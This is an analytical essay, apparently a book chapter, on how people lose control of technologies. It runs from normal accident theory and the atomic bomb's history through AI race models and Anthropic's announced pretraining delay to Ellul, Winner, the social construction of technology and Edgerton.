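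Perrow was much too pessimistic about commercial flying. In 2001 he accepted that it was "about as safe as anything risky can be", but he expected the growth of air travel to guarantee catastrophic accidents every month. In the two safer groups of countries, seven accidents killed 153 passengers from 2018 to 2022.

### Can evidence refute normal accident theory?

Perrow could reply that he called normal accidents inevitable and rare but never said how often they happen. But then almost any accident rate is consistent with his theory. He could also argue that aviation became safer because it became simpler, but modern airliners carry far more software than those of the 1970s, and MCAS made the 737 MAX more complex.

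Hopkins objects in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers very few accidents and that its concepts are badly defined. Rochlin and colleagues had listed Bhopal and Chernobyl as meeting Perrow's criteria for normal accidents, but Perrow excluded both because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. If specialists cannot agree on which accidents count as normal accidents, nobody can tell whether complex systems have more of them.

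Perrow himself admitted that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled an industry was partly from how many accidents it had, which would make his argument circular. He proposed that researchers test the scheme on systems outside his book, with stricter measurements. Wolf and Berniker did this for petrochemical plants in 1999, and Perrow reports that their results supported him.

Leveson and colleagues think Perrow is wrong to classify whole industries, because two plants that make the same product can have very different designs. They add that mining is dangerous despite its low position on his chart. Their criticism is less fair when they cite the high accident rates of chemical plants, because Perrow had put those plants among the most vulnerable systems.

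### Safety as a control problem

Leveson and colleagues' larger complaint is that both schools confuse safety with reliability. A reliable part does what its specification requires, whereas a safe system avoids unacceptable losses. A factory that reliably makes chemicals is still unsafe if it poisons its neighbours.

The Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999 even though, by one account, all of its parts worked as specified. When the spacecraft opened its legs during the descent, the movement produced a brief, expected signal in the landing sensors. The software treated this signal as a landing and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Backup sensors or a second copy of the software could well have produced the same error.

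Leveson and colleagues therefore treat safety as a control problem. In this approach, engineers and managers first decide which states the system must never enter, such as having its engines off while still above the ground. They then make sure that someone or something can prevent each one and has accurate information about what the system is doing. The approach applies to managers and regulators as well as to machines. It also fits Three Mile Island, where the operators controlled the water supply but misunderstood the reactor's condition.

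The view that accidents result from inadequate control may be about as hard to refute as Perrow's, because an investigator can say control was inadequate after almost any accident. But it gives designers more to do, because they can look for missing information and conflicting instructions before anything goes wrong. It also offers more choices than adding backups or shutting the system down. Perrow wanted some of the same remedies, including simpler designs and looser coupling, though he thought society should abandon some systems whose accidents could be catastrophic.

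Leveson and colleagues also used their approach to model NASA's plans to return people to the Moon. In their simulation, trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because hurried work had to be redone, and made the design much less safe. Early attention to safety improved the schedule and the budget. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about rework, but NASA's managers, who had not expected them, found the analysis very convincing.

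## Why makers lose control to rivals and users

Makers can lose control of a technology that works exactly as they designed it. Rivals may copy it, as other builders did with Fulton's steamboat and Watt's governor. A sponsor may take over decisions about it. Users may find purposes the maker never had in mind. Thomas Edison expected people to use his phonograph mainly for dictation, and took years to accept that most customers wanted music.

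Edison's mistake did little harm. The physicists who developed the atomic bomb lost control in all three ways, though some of them foresaw this and tried to prevent it.

### Leo Szilard's attempt at secrecy

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons that split more atoms. If the number of atoms split doubled each time, 80 doublings would split about half a kilogram of uranium. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for England, thought of the chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew which element could sustain one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what he did next from letters and interviews.

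News that uranium atoms could split reached New York in January 1939. Szilard, who had moved there, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He doubted that a chain reaction would work and thought the cautious thing was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was safer to assume that it would work.

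On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris group was working on the same problem, that he might cable in a few weeks to propose secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own uranium work but not secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. After Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, argued for secrecy, Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay the Columbia papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to record who made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels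 Bohr went along despite his doubts.

Joliot replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because the American press had already reported similar work in Washington. Szilard answered that the Washington result was harmless and that the scientists there had promised to cooperate. Joliot decided to publish anyway, and on 22 April his group reported that each split atom released three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number made a chain reaction look possible.

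The US government's 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter that was already in print. Weart found that Joliot also refused because he believed in open science and feared losing credit for his work and the money to develop nuclear power. He thought that bombs were many years away and that private manuscripts would reach Germany anyway. As far as he knew, the plan came from two refugees with little standing at Columbia.

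Joliot could have waited, and Szilard could have made a definite proposal in February. Fermi could have asked for secrecy in his own letter, and Weart thinks the French would have found the plan more plausible coming from him. But the plan would still have needed everyone's cooperation. If ten laboratories each had a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 35 per cent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this kind of problem, in which the least cautious participant decides the outcome for everyone, the "unilateralist's curse".

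The French had measured the neutrons mainly with power stations in mind, but their April paper led physicists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, to alert their governments to the possibility of a bomb. Secrecy might not have delayed this for long. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer had independently thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another.

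American physicists did manage to censor themselves a year later, as German troops overran France. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee of physicists before printing them. Fermi also agreed, under pressure, not to publish his measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs, which showed that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. But Ord notes that Soviet scientists realised the Americans must be working on a bomb when prominent names disappeared from the journals.

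### The government takes over

Physicists could discover the chain reaction with small budgets, but building a bomb took factories that only a government could pay for. Szilard himself helped bring in the American government, through a letter that he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939. The government spent only $15 million on the project in the first three years, then about $1.8 billion in the next three. General Leslie Groves took charge in 1942 and decided who could know what. From then on, scientists could leave the project but had little power to redirect it.

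Most of them had joined because they feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. But *Are you really in a race?* reports that Germany decided against a full bomb project in 1942, and argues that the American race to build one therefore rested on a mistake. Ord finds it surprising that the United States and Britain spied so little on the German programme, given how much they feared it. They may still have been right to start, since they had good reason to worry in 1942 and assuming that Germany was not trying would have been a terrible gamble. But they could have tried much harder to check. American investigators following the troops across Europe did not find convincing evidence that Germany was not building a bomb until late 1944.

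Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team. He believed that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using one, and he left when he learned that Germany had given up trying to build it. He later recalled Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Security officers suspected Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

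Historians usually describe Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. Ord cites an estimate that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists worked on it. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat wrote that many had stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save lives by ending the war with Japan, or worried about their careers. The hope of saving lives was a serious reason, but a new one. The original purpose had gone, but work continued at full speed, as often happens in destination-focused development.

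Rotblat's departure made no visible difference to the project. If Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, had left with a dozen senior colleagues, the work might well have slowed. Groves and his superiors could have replaced some of them, but not quickly.

In June 1945, after Germany had surrendered, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, sent the government the Franck Report, named after their chairman, James Franck. They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly through secrecy or by buying up uranium, and that other countries might catch up in three or four years. They also argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island.

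Four scientists who advised the government, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. A committee of senior officials had already recommended using the bomb without warning. President Truman and his secretary of war, Henry Stimson, could still have chosen otherwise, but the Chicago group could only advise them, and other scientists were advising the opposite.

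Szilard then organised a petition to Truman. Teller considered circulating it at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it, according to the Nuclear Museum. Groves and the military did everything they could to keep the petition from the president. Szilard had wanted secrecy to keep the bomb from Hitler, and the same secrecy now made it easy for Groves to stop his petition.

Langosco's *Linkpost* (2022) reviews a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis on why the scientists had so little influence. He accepts that the scientists needed to better understand the institutions they were dealing with, but is less convinced by the stronger claim that people can reliably affect such decisions only by making them themselves. The success of Breit's committee, which had no government authority, supports his doubts. But persuading editors to wait is much easier than persuading a general to give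 up a weapon.

### The Soviet test of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the Americans. The Franck Report had predicted roughly this timing, but Groves had expected the American monopoly to last perhaps 20 years.

Spies helped the Soviet bomb program. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Ord reports that, by common estimates, spying saved them one to two years, so they would probably have had a bomb by 1951 even without spies.

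One of the most valuable secrets was that a bomb could work. Governments had hesitated to pay for a project that might take decades or fail, and the bombing of Hiroshima removed that doubt. Groves also published the Smyth Report that August, to tell scientists what they could discuss and what they had to keep secret. The first version mentioned that some reactor products absorb neutrons and can shut the reactor down. Groves's staff removed that sentence from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line and concluded that it must be important.

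Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Many other countries that could have built bombs chose not to. Stalin could have made the same choice, and he and Truman could have agreed on international control in 1946. But after Hiroshima, American scientists could no longer prevent a Soviet bomb by keeping quiet.

### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

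*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race can push developers to take risks they would avoid if they had no rivals. The paper is about AI, but its model applies to any technology that gives a large advantage to whoever finishes first.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins, and its technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

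Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, enmity is 1, and both teams know all this. The table shows how far A must cut its precautions to match B's score. To win, A needs to cut them only slightly further.

| B's safety | B's score | A's safety | Chance of disaster if A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.0 (already ahead) | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
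| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 70% |

B keeps cutting precautions because losing is worth nothing to it, while winning with some precautions left is worth something. It stops when it has none left, because winning would then mean certain disaster. A wins with a safety level of 0.3, equal to its lead, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

Lower enmity makes the race safer. If A's safety is s, B can win by setting its own just below s − 0.3, so winning is worth about s − 0.3 to B. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. B stops competing when these are equal, which gives

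s = 0.3/e

With enmity of 0.5, A can keep its safety at 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average danger when each team's capability is random. The next table applies their formulas to capabilities between 0 and 2, with an enmity of 1.

| What teams know | Disaster risk with two teams | Disaster risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
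| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, since the leader is likely to have a closer rival. Knowing rivals' progress can, more surprisingly, also add danger. Two teams that can see they are close both have a strong reason to cut precautions. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to, because it may already be winning, and cutting precautions would then only add danger.

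However, adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. Two teams can also be safer if they know each other's positions than if each knows only its own, when enmity is low and precautions slow teams down a lot.

### What the race model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way out of the race, but their model does not include them. In the example with enmity of 0.5, a binding agreement to take full precautions would help both teams, raising A's payoff from 0.6 to 1 and B's from 0.3 to 0.5. But if A kept its promise, B could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, which would raise its payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.7. The agreement would therefore need enforcement.

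Enforcement requires information about what rivals are doing. The model treats this information mostly as a danger, though Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continually instead of choosing it once. Both firms race when the risk of disaster is low, while a higher risk and faster progress on safety favour going slowly together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in such a model hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. Whether openness helps therefore depends a lot on whether teams can respond to what they learn about their rivals.

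Fear of coming second can also outweigh any concern about risk. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. This result depends on how bad they think losing would be, and they may be wrong.

These models show what rational teams do in a race, but they can't be used to tell whether a rival has dropped out. The Manhattan Project physicists' biggest mistake was thinking they were still racing Germany after it had dropped out. The models also leave out governments, which can regulate all the teams in a country at once.

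### Anthropic's six-week delay

AI development has also moved to whoever can pay for it. Machine-learning models like those behind ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities. Chesterman (2025) reports in *Silicon Sovereigns* that by 2022, companies were releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked. He adds that most governments outside the European Union have hesitated to pass new AI laws, partly because they fear losing ground to others.

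In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that companies must improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted it and Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can copy the model, so the delay was partly meant to help Anthropic keep control of it.

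Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the estimate is probably slightly too low.

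Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Lifland expects this to have more effect because it would apply to every such model. If the waits continued throughout a period of rapid progress, they would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay the arrival of superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development.

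### Should one developer slow down alone?

The case against slowing down alone is that a less careful rival may develop the technology first. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley imagines a company that estimates an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if it develops AI quickly itself, and a 60 per cent chance if someone else does. Stopping and leaving development to others would then make a good outcome less likely. But if the company would otherwise be certain to finish first, a delay that raised its own figure to 85 per cent would be worthwhile as long as it gave rivals less than a 20 per cent chance of overtaking.

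The weakness of this argument is that every company can make it. If two companies each believe that they are the careful one, both will hurry, and at least one of them is wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing also makes opponents more likely to race, so a country or company that hurries to protect itself may create the rival it fears. Restraint could make rivals less likely to race by showing them that they have less to fear.

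Amodei makes a different case for setting an example. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best for the leading company. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's attempt to stay in the lead also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a poor trade if the practices they copy are still inadequate.

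Others think the announced steps are much too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares them to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

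The estimate of two or three days is good evidence that the delay alone will not give the world much time. It does not cover Anthropic's stated reasons for waiting, which were to make the model safer and its weights harder to steal. A company with a lead of a few months can probably wait six weeks for those benefits and stay ahead, but it would lose its lead during the years of slower development that Lifland thinks are necessary, so he wants an international agreement that includes China.

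In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

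Amodei has proposed, among other things, that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly an employee's access, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could help with Joliot's doubt in 1939 about whether everyone else would keep to the agreement. But an evaluator at one company cannot see what that company's rivals are doing, so the rivals would have to let evaluators in too.

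## Does technology set its own course?

Some AI companies feel forced to hurry because they fear their rivals. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul described a pressure that would continue even without rivals. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, he made one of the strongest claims of lost control by any serious scholar, arguing that people could still control particular machines but had lost the ability to decide where technology as a whole was going.

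### Ellul's "technique"

Ellul used "technique" to mean any method people worked out rationally to get the most efficient result. An assembly line fits this definition, but so do a filing system, an advertising campaign and an athlete's training plan.

Ellul thought the search for efficiency makes choices automatic. If one furnace produces four tonnes of steel and another produces three for the same money, a manager who wants steel has no decision left to make. Ellul, as quoted by Winner, described a person in this position as "a device for recording effects and results", whose work a machine could do.

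Ellul also argued that technique keeps extending because each efficient method creates a need for others. For example, when cars fill the streets, cities hire traffic engineers. Meanwhile, people stop examining the purposes the methods originally served. He wrote that they still talk about happiness and justice but no longer know what these would require.

Early readers of Ellul had doubts. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* describes a conference at which the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of an essay by Ellul but said it made technology "a Frankenstein's monster". Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, thought the notion of technique was too broad. Piel's complaint seems more damaging, because if technique includes filing, it is hard to imagine a society without technique, and so hard to find a case that would prove Ellul wrong.

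Efficiency also depends on what people decide to measure. Suppose ten workers with a machine harvest five acres of tomatoes a day and crush a tenth of the crop, while by hand they harvest one acre and crush almost nothing. The machine gives more tomatoes per worker, and hand picking gives more per acre. Someone has to choose a measure before calling either method more efficient. Ellul could reply that competition forces the choice, because a grower who ignores costs goes out of business. That is often true, but much of the pressure on growers then comes from the market, and governments can change what growers pay for land, water and labour.

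Ellul did not think the outcome was certain. In a foreword to the American edition, he wrote that events would follow the course he described if people gave up their responsibilities, and he hoped the book would make them less likely to do so.

### Heidegger on the wish for mastery

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger started *The Question Concerning Technology* from the ordinary view that technology is a means to human ends and that people must learn to handle it properly. As technology threatens to slip from human control, he wrote, "the will to mastery becomes all the more urgent." He thought that this drive for mastery repeated the problem.

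Heidegger argued that modern technology is above all a way of seeing the world, in which everything appears as stock waiting for use. An old wooden bridge joined the banks of the Rhine and left the river as it was, whereas a hydroelectric plant turns the river into a supplier of water power. A forester may walk the same path as his grandfather, but the paper industry's demand for cellulose now directs his work. Heidegger thought people come to see one another this way too, and cited the phrase "human resources" as evidence.

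In Heidegger's view, a programme to master technology would treat technology itself as one more thing to manage. Suppose a river authority finds that its dams are killing fish, so it installs sensors, sets quotas and adjusts the flow every hour. The fish may recover, but the authority now manages the river more completely than before. For Heidegger, the deeper danger would remain, because people would be even less able to see the river as anything except a thing to manage.

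Heidegger denied that technology was a fate, in the sense of a course that nobody could alter. He rejected both pushing on blindly and rebelling helplessly, and hoped that reflection and art might keep other ways of seeing alive. His account explains well how people can solve every problem they notice without asking what they are doing it for, but it is much less help to anyone deciding whether to build the dam. It does not distinguish a dam that powers a hospital from one that powers a weapons factory, because both use the river in the same way. People who live on fish will also care a great deal whether the sensors work. Heidegger's former student Hans Jonas later looked for rules that could guide such decisions.

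### Drift among the reindeer herders

Winner wanted to keep what was right in Ellul without suggesting that machines have a will. He proposed technological drift, in which people introduce many technologies for narrow purposes and the combined effects change society in ways nobody chose.

His best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi of Sevettijärvi in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher there used a snowmobile for fishing trips, and reindeer herders soon bought their own. The machines were fast enough to gather the animals in a single roundup, so the herders stopped staying close to the reindeer in winter. The tame reindeer then went wild, and only organised groups of snowmobiles could bring them in.

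The herds also shrank, possibly because the fast roundups put too much strain on pregnant females. Families needed cash to buy and maintain machines while they owned fewer animals, and many sold their stock and left herding. Some became wage labourers. A highly equal society quickly divided into winners and losers.

The snowmobiles worked as their makers had promised, and each herder had a sensible reason to buy one. The Skolts chose faster herding, but nobody proposed or voted for the wild reindeer and unemployment that followed. The herders might have protected the herds by limiting roundups late in pregnancy, but they would first have had to suspect that the roundups were doing harm.

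People have long known that actions have unintended consequences. Winner quotes the Athenian poet and lawmaker Solon, who warned about 2,600 years ago that nobody can tell how an action will end. But Winner thought people could have foreseen many modern side effects, such as the growing noise of cities, and had made no plans to prevent them. People also count on unexpected benefits. If inventors could release only technologies whose uses they fully understood, society would lose many of these benefits along with the harms. Winner called this "voluntary determinism" because societies accept technology's unplanned course in exchange for progress.

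Drift is a particular problem for democracies that rely on interest groups. People organise to defend an interest once they know it is in danger, but users of a new technology may not see the danger until the damage is done. Winner called the resulting politics "barndoor closure", after the habit of shutting the barn door once the horses have gone. He described something very close to Collingridge's dilemma three years before Collingridge published it.

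### The technological imperative

A society that adopts a technology also has to supply whatever it needs to work. Winner calls this the technological imperative. Cars need fuel, roads and repair shops, and the repair shops need trained mechanics. He takes a longer example from the historian David Landes. Textile machinery increased the demand for steam engines and coal, and the engines needed iron, which took more coal to make. Moving all these goods led to railways and steamships, which needed still more iron and coal.

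An invention can also create a shortage. Winner points out that hearts were not scarce before surgeons learned to transplant them, because everyone already had one.

The imperative is conditional, which makes it weaker than its name suggests. A country has to build power stations only if it wants the electricity, and it can often choose which kind to build. Winner argues that people rarely see all the requirements when they make the first choice. By the time the later ones emerge, refusing them would mean giving up something everyone already uses.

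### How school tests changed schooling

In reverse adaptation, people adjust their aims to fit their technical means. This goes further than either technological drift or the technological imperative. Winner's clearest institutional example is the entrance test American colleges used in the 1970s.

Schools wanted pupils to learn, among other things, to write well. Colleges needed to compare huge numbers of applicants from different schools, so the College Board used an admissions test that a computer could score. The computer read pencil marks in boxes, so the questions were multiple-choice. Pupils and teachers soon learned what the test rewarded, and many pupils spent much of their final school years practising for it. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the test did not require it.

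Suppose a teacher has 100 hours to prepare a class for a test. An hour on vocabulary adds 1 point to the average score, and an hour on essays adds 0.2. A teacher who divides the time equally raises the average by 60 points, while one who spends it all on vocabulary raises it by 100. Anyone who compares the two classes by their scores will conclude that the second teacher is much better, even though the first class also learned to write essays.

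An accident investigator would find nothing wrong with this system. The computers score the answers correctly, the pupils work hard, and nobody involved wants worse writing.

The example does not quite prove Winner's point. Teachers who complained about the loss of writing still knew what they wanted, so the test had changed their behaviour more than their aims. To show that the test had changed people's aims, Winner would need evidence that later teachers, or the parents who chose schools, came to see high scores as the purpose of education. That seems likely in some places, but Winner gives no such evidence.

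The College Board could also change the test, but it had much less control over what people did to succeed at it. In 2005 it added an essay. Markers had only a few minutes for each one, and Les Perelman, a writing teacher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that an essay's length strongly predicted its score. This gave pupils a reason to write long essays rather than good ones. The Board made the essay optional in 2016 and dropped it for most pupils in 2021.

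Large organisations may adapt their purposes to the equipment and staff they already have. Once NASA had put people on the Moon, it needed a reason to keep its engineers and facilities together. According to Winner, it proposed a space shuttle, new aircraft, planetary exploration and colonies on asteroids, always arguing that the country should not break up such a capable team. President Nixon approved the shuttle in 1972. NASA initially planned for weekly flights but never managed more than nine in a year, and the effort to fly more often added to the pressure on staff before the *Challenger* disaster.

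NASA's search for work fits Winner's theory well, but the agency did not get most of what it wanted. Its budget, adjusted for inflation, fell by more than half between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s. NASA could suggest new goals that suited its abilities, but the White House and Congress decided which to fund.

### How the bicycle got its shape

Social constructivists reject the idea that a technology sets its own course. They study how particular groups of people argued over a design and settled it. Pinch and Bijker made this case in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), using the bicycle as their example.

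The fashionable bicycle of the 1870s had a huge front wheel with the pedals fixed directly to it. Each turn of the pedals moved the rider forward by the wheel's circumference:

distance = π × D

where D is the wheel's diameter. A 54-inch wheel covers about 14 feet per turn and a 30-inch wheel only about 8, so riders who wanted speed wanted a big wheel. They also sat high above it, and a stone in the road could throw them over the handlebars.

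People disagreed about what the high-wheeler was. Athletic young men saw a fast machine on which they could show off their courage, while many women and older men saw a dangerous one that they could not or would not ride. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretative flexibility, and they call people who see an object in the same way a relevant social group. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* also lists manufacturers and "anti-cyclists", who disliked cycling, among these groups.

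Manufacturers responded to these groups with different designs. A chain drive broke the link between speed and a big wheel, because the distance per turn became

distance = π × D × (teeth on the pedal wheel ÷ teeth on the rear wheel)

If the pedal wheel has twice as many teeth, a 30-inch wheel covers nearly 16 feet per turn, more than the high-wheeler did.

John Boyd Dunlop introduced his air tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration, which bothered riders of low-wheeled bicycles more than it bothered racers. Many racers thought the fat tyres looked ridiculous until bicycles fitted with them started winning. They then accepted the tyre as the solution to a different problem, how to go faster. Pinch and Bijker call it closure when groups stop arguing because they consider a problem solved.

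The modern bicycle design took nineteen years to settle, according to Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*. By the end, people took it for granted that a bicycle had low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres. Women, older men and racing cyclists had mattered most to the result. But the design was not final. In the 1970s, riders in California began building rugged bicycles for mountain tracks, and a new design spread from there.

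The history of the bicycle refutes the idea that each design led logically to the next, but it is weaker evidence against the view that better designs win in the end. The chain drive made bicycles both fast and safe, and the air tyre made them faster, regardless of what racers thought of its looks. The social groups explain why makers worked on safety and why the process took so long, while physics explains much of why one design then satisfied nearly everybody.

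### Who is missing from the story?

Winner's main complaint in *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* (1993) was that constructivists showed "an almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice". In his view, they explain why one design was adopted over others, but seldom ask how it then affected communities, daily life or the distribution of power. He also asked who decides which groups are relevant. A historian who follows the people arguing over a design will miss those who had no part in the dispute.

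In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, Winner accepted that studying social circumstances was a needed corrective to naive determinism, but he thought the machines deserved attention too. One of his examples was a tomato harvester, developed by researchers at the University of California, that cut whole plants and shook off the fruit. Breeders developed tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive it. Machine picking saved growers about five to seven dollars a ton, but small farms could not easily afford the machines. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

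Winner did not think anyone had plotted against farm workers. Researchers wanted to make farming more efficient, growers wanted lower costs, and each improvement favoured the larger growers who could use it. A history of how engineers, breeders and growers agreed on a design could be accurate and still barely mention the pickers.

Constructivists can answer part of this criticism by including more people in their accounts. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later survey of the approach, draws on political economy to include differences in power. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* starts from Winner's criticism and distinguishes strong from mild constructivism. The mild version can accept that a machine has real effects once it is built, which seems necessary for any account of the harvester.

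The harvester also gives constructivists some support. Growers adopted it very quickly after Congress let a programme for Mexican farm workers expire in 1964. If Congress had extended the programme, growers would probably have adopted the machine later, even with the same design.

### "Technology" as a word that hides people

In *Technology*, the historian Leo Marx (2010) argued that the word itself is part of the problem. Until the late nineteenth century, "technology" usually meant the study of practical arts, not the machines. The economic historian Arnold Toynbee lectured on the Industrial Revolution in 1880–81 without using the word, and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1911 had no entry for it. The modern sense became popular only in the 1930s.

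Marx thought the new word filled a gap. People could point to a steam engine, but a railway also included track, investors, trained workers and standard time zones, and it had no clear boundary. "Technology" was vague enough to cover all of these, but that vagueness also made it easy to treat a large set of human arrangements as a single thing with powers of its own.

The Great Migration of black Americans to northern cities was well under way by the First World War, while machines still picked less than a tenth of the American cotton crop in 1950. The familiar statement that the cotton-picking machine transformed southern farming and set off the migration does not fit these dates. It also attributes these changes to the machine and leaves out the landowners who bought it. Mechanisation probably pushed many later migrants off the land, but other people left to escape violence and segregation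 or to take factory jobs.

Marx concludes that "technology, as such, makes nothing happen". This is right about technology in general, because a category that includes both ploughs and telephones is too broad to explain much, but it would go too far if applied to particular machines. An overheated boiler can explode even though no one on board wants it to, and wild reindeer limit what a herder can do next year. A good explanation has to include both the people who made the decisions and the equipment that limited them.

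Marx also found an older version of Winner's worry about ends. Benjamin Franklin and his fellow revolutionaries valued inventions as a means to a freer and more just society. In a speech at the opening of a railway in 1847, Senator Daniel Webster, whose supporters included factory owners and financiers, treated the railway itself as proof of progress. Henry Thoreau, who was living at Walden Pond that year, called such inventions "improved means to an unimproved end".

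### Edgerton on old technologies

The British historian David Edgerton studied the technologies people used, whereas stories of unstoppable progress usually follow inventions in the order they appeared. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he points out that the German army of the Second World War, famous for its tanks and rockets, depended heavily on horses and invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with more than 600,000 of them.

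The bicycle is a better example, because people had reasons to use it besides lacking something newer. In 1950, the world's factories made roughly as many bicycles as cars. By 2000, they were making about 100 million bicycles a year and about 40 million cars. Anyone who saw the bicycle as a stage on the way to the car would have predicted this trend badly.

Edgerton also asks how much difference an invention made compared with the next best alternative. The economist Robert Fogel had made this comparison for American railways in 1964. He estimated that without them, and with more canals and better roads, the country's output in 1890 would have been less than 5 per cent lower. Other economists dispute the figure, but the method guards against the common mistake of crediting a technology with everything people did with it.

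People also abandon impressive technologies. Airlines flew passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, then stopped in 2003. Edgerton's histories tend to include such failures, which stories of progress leave out.

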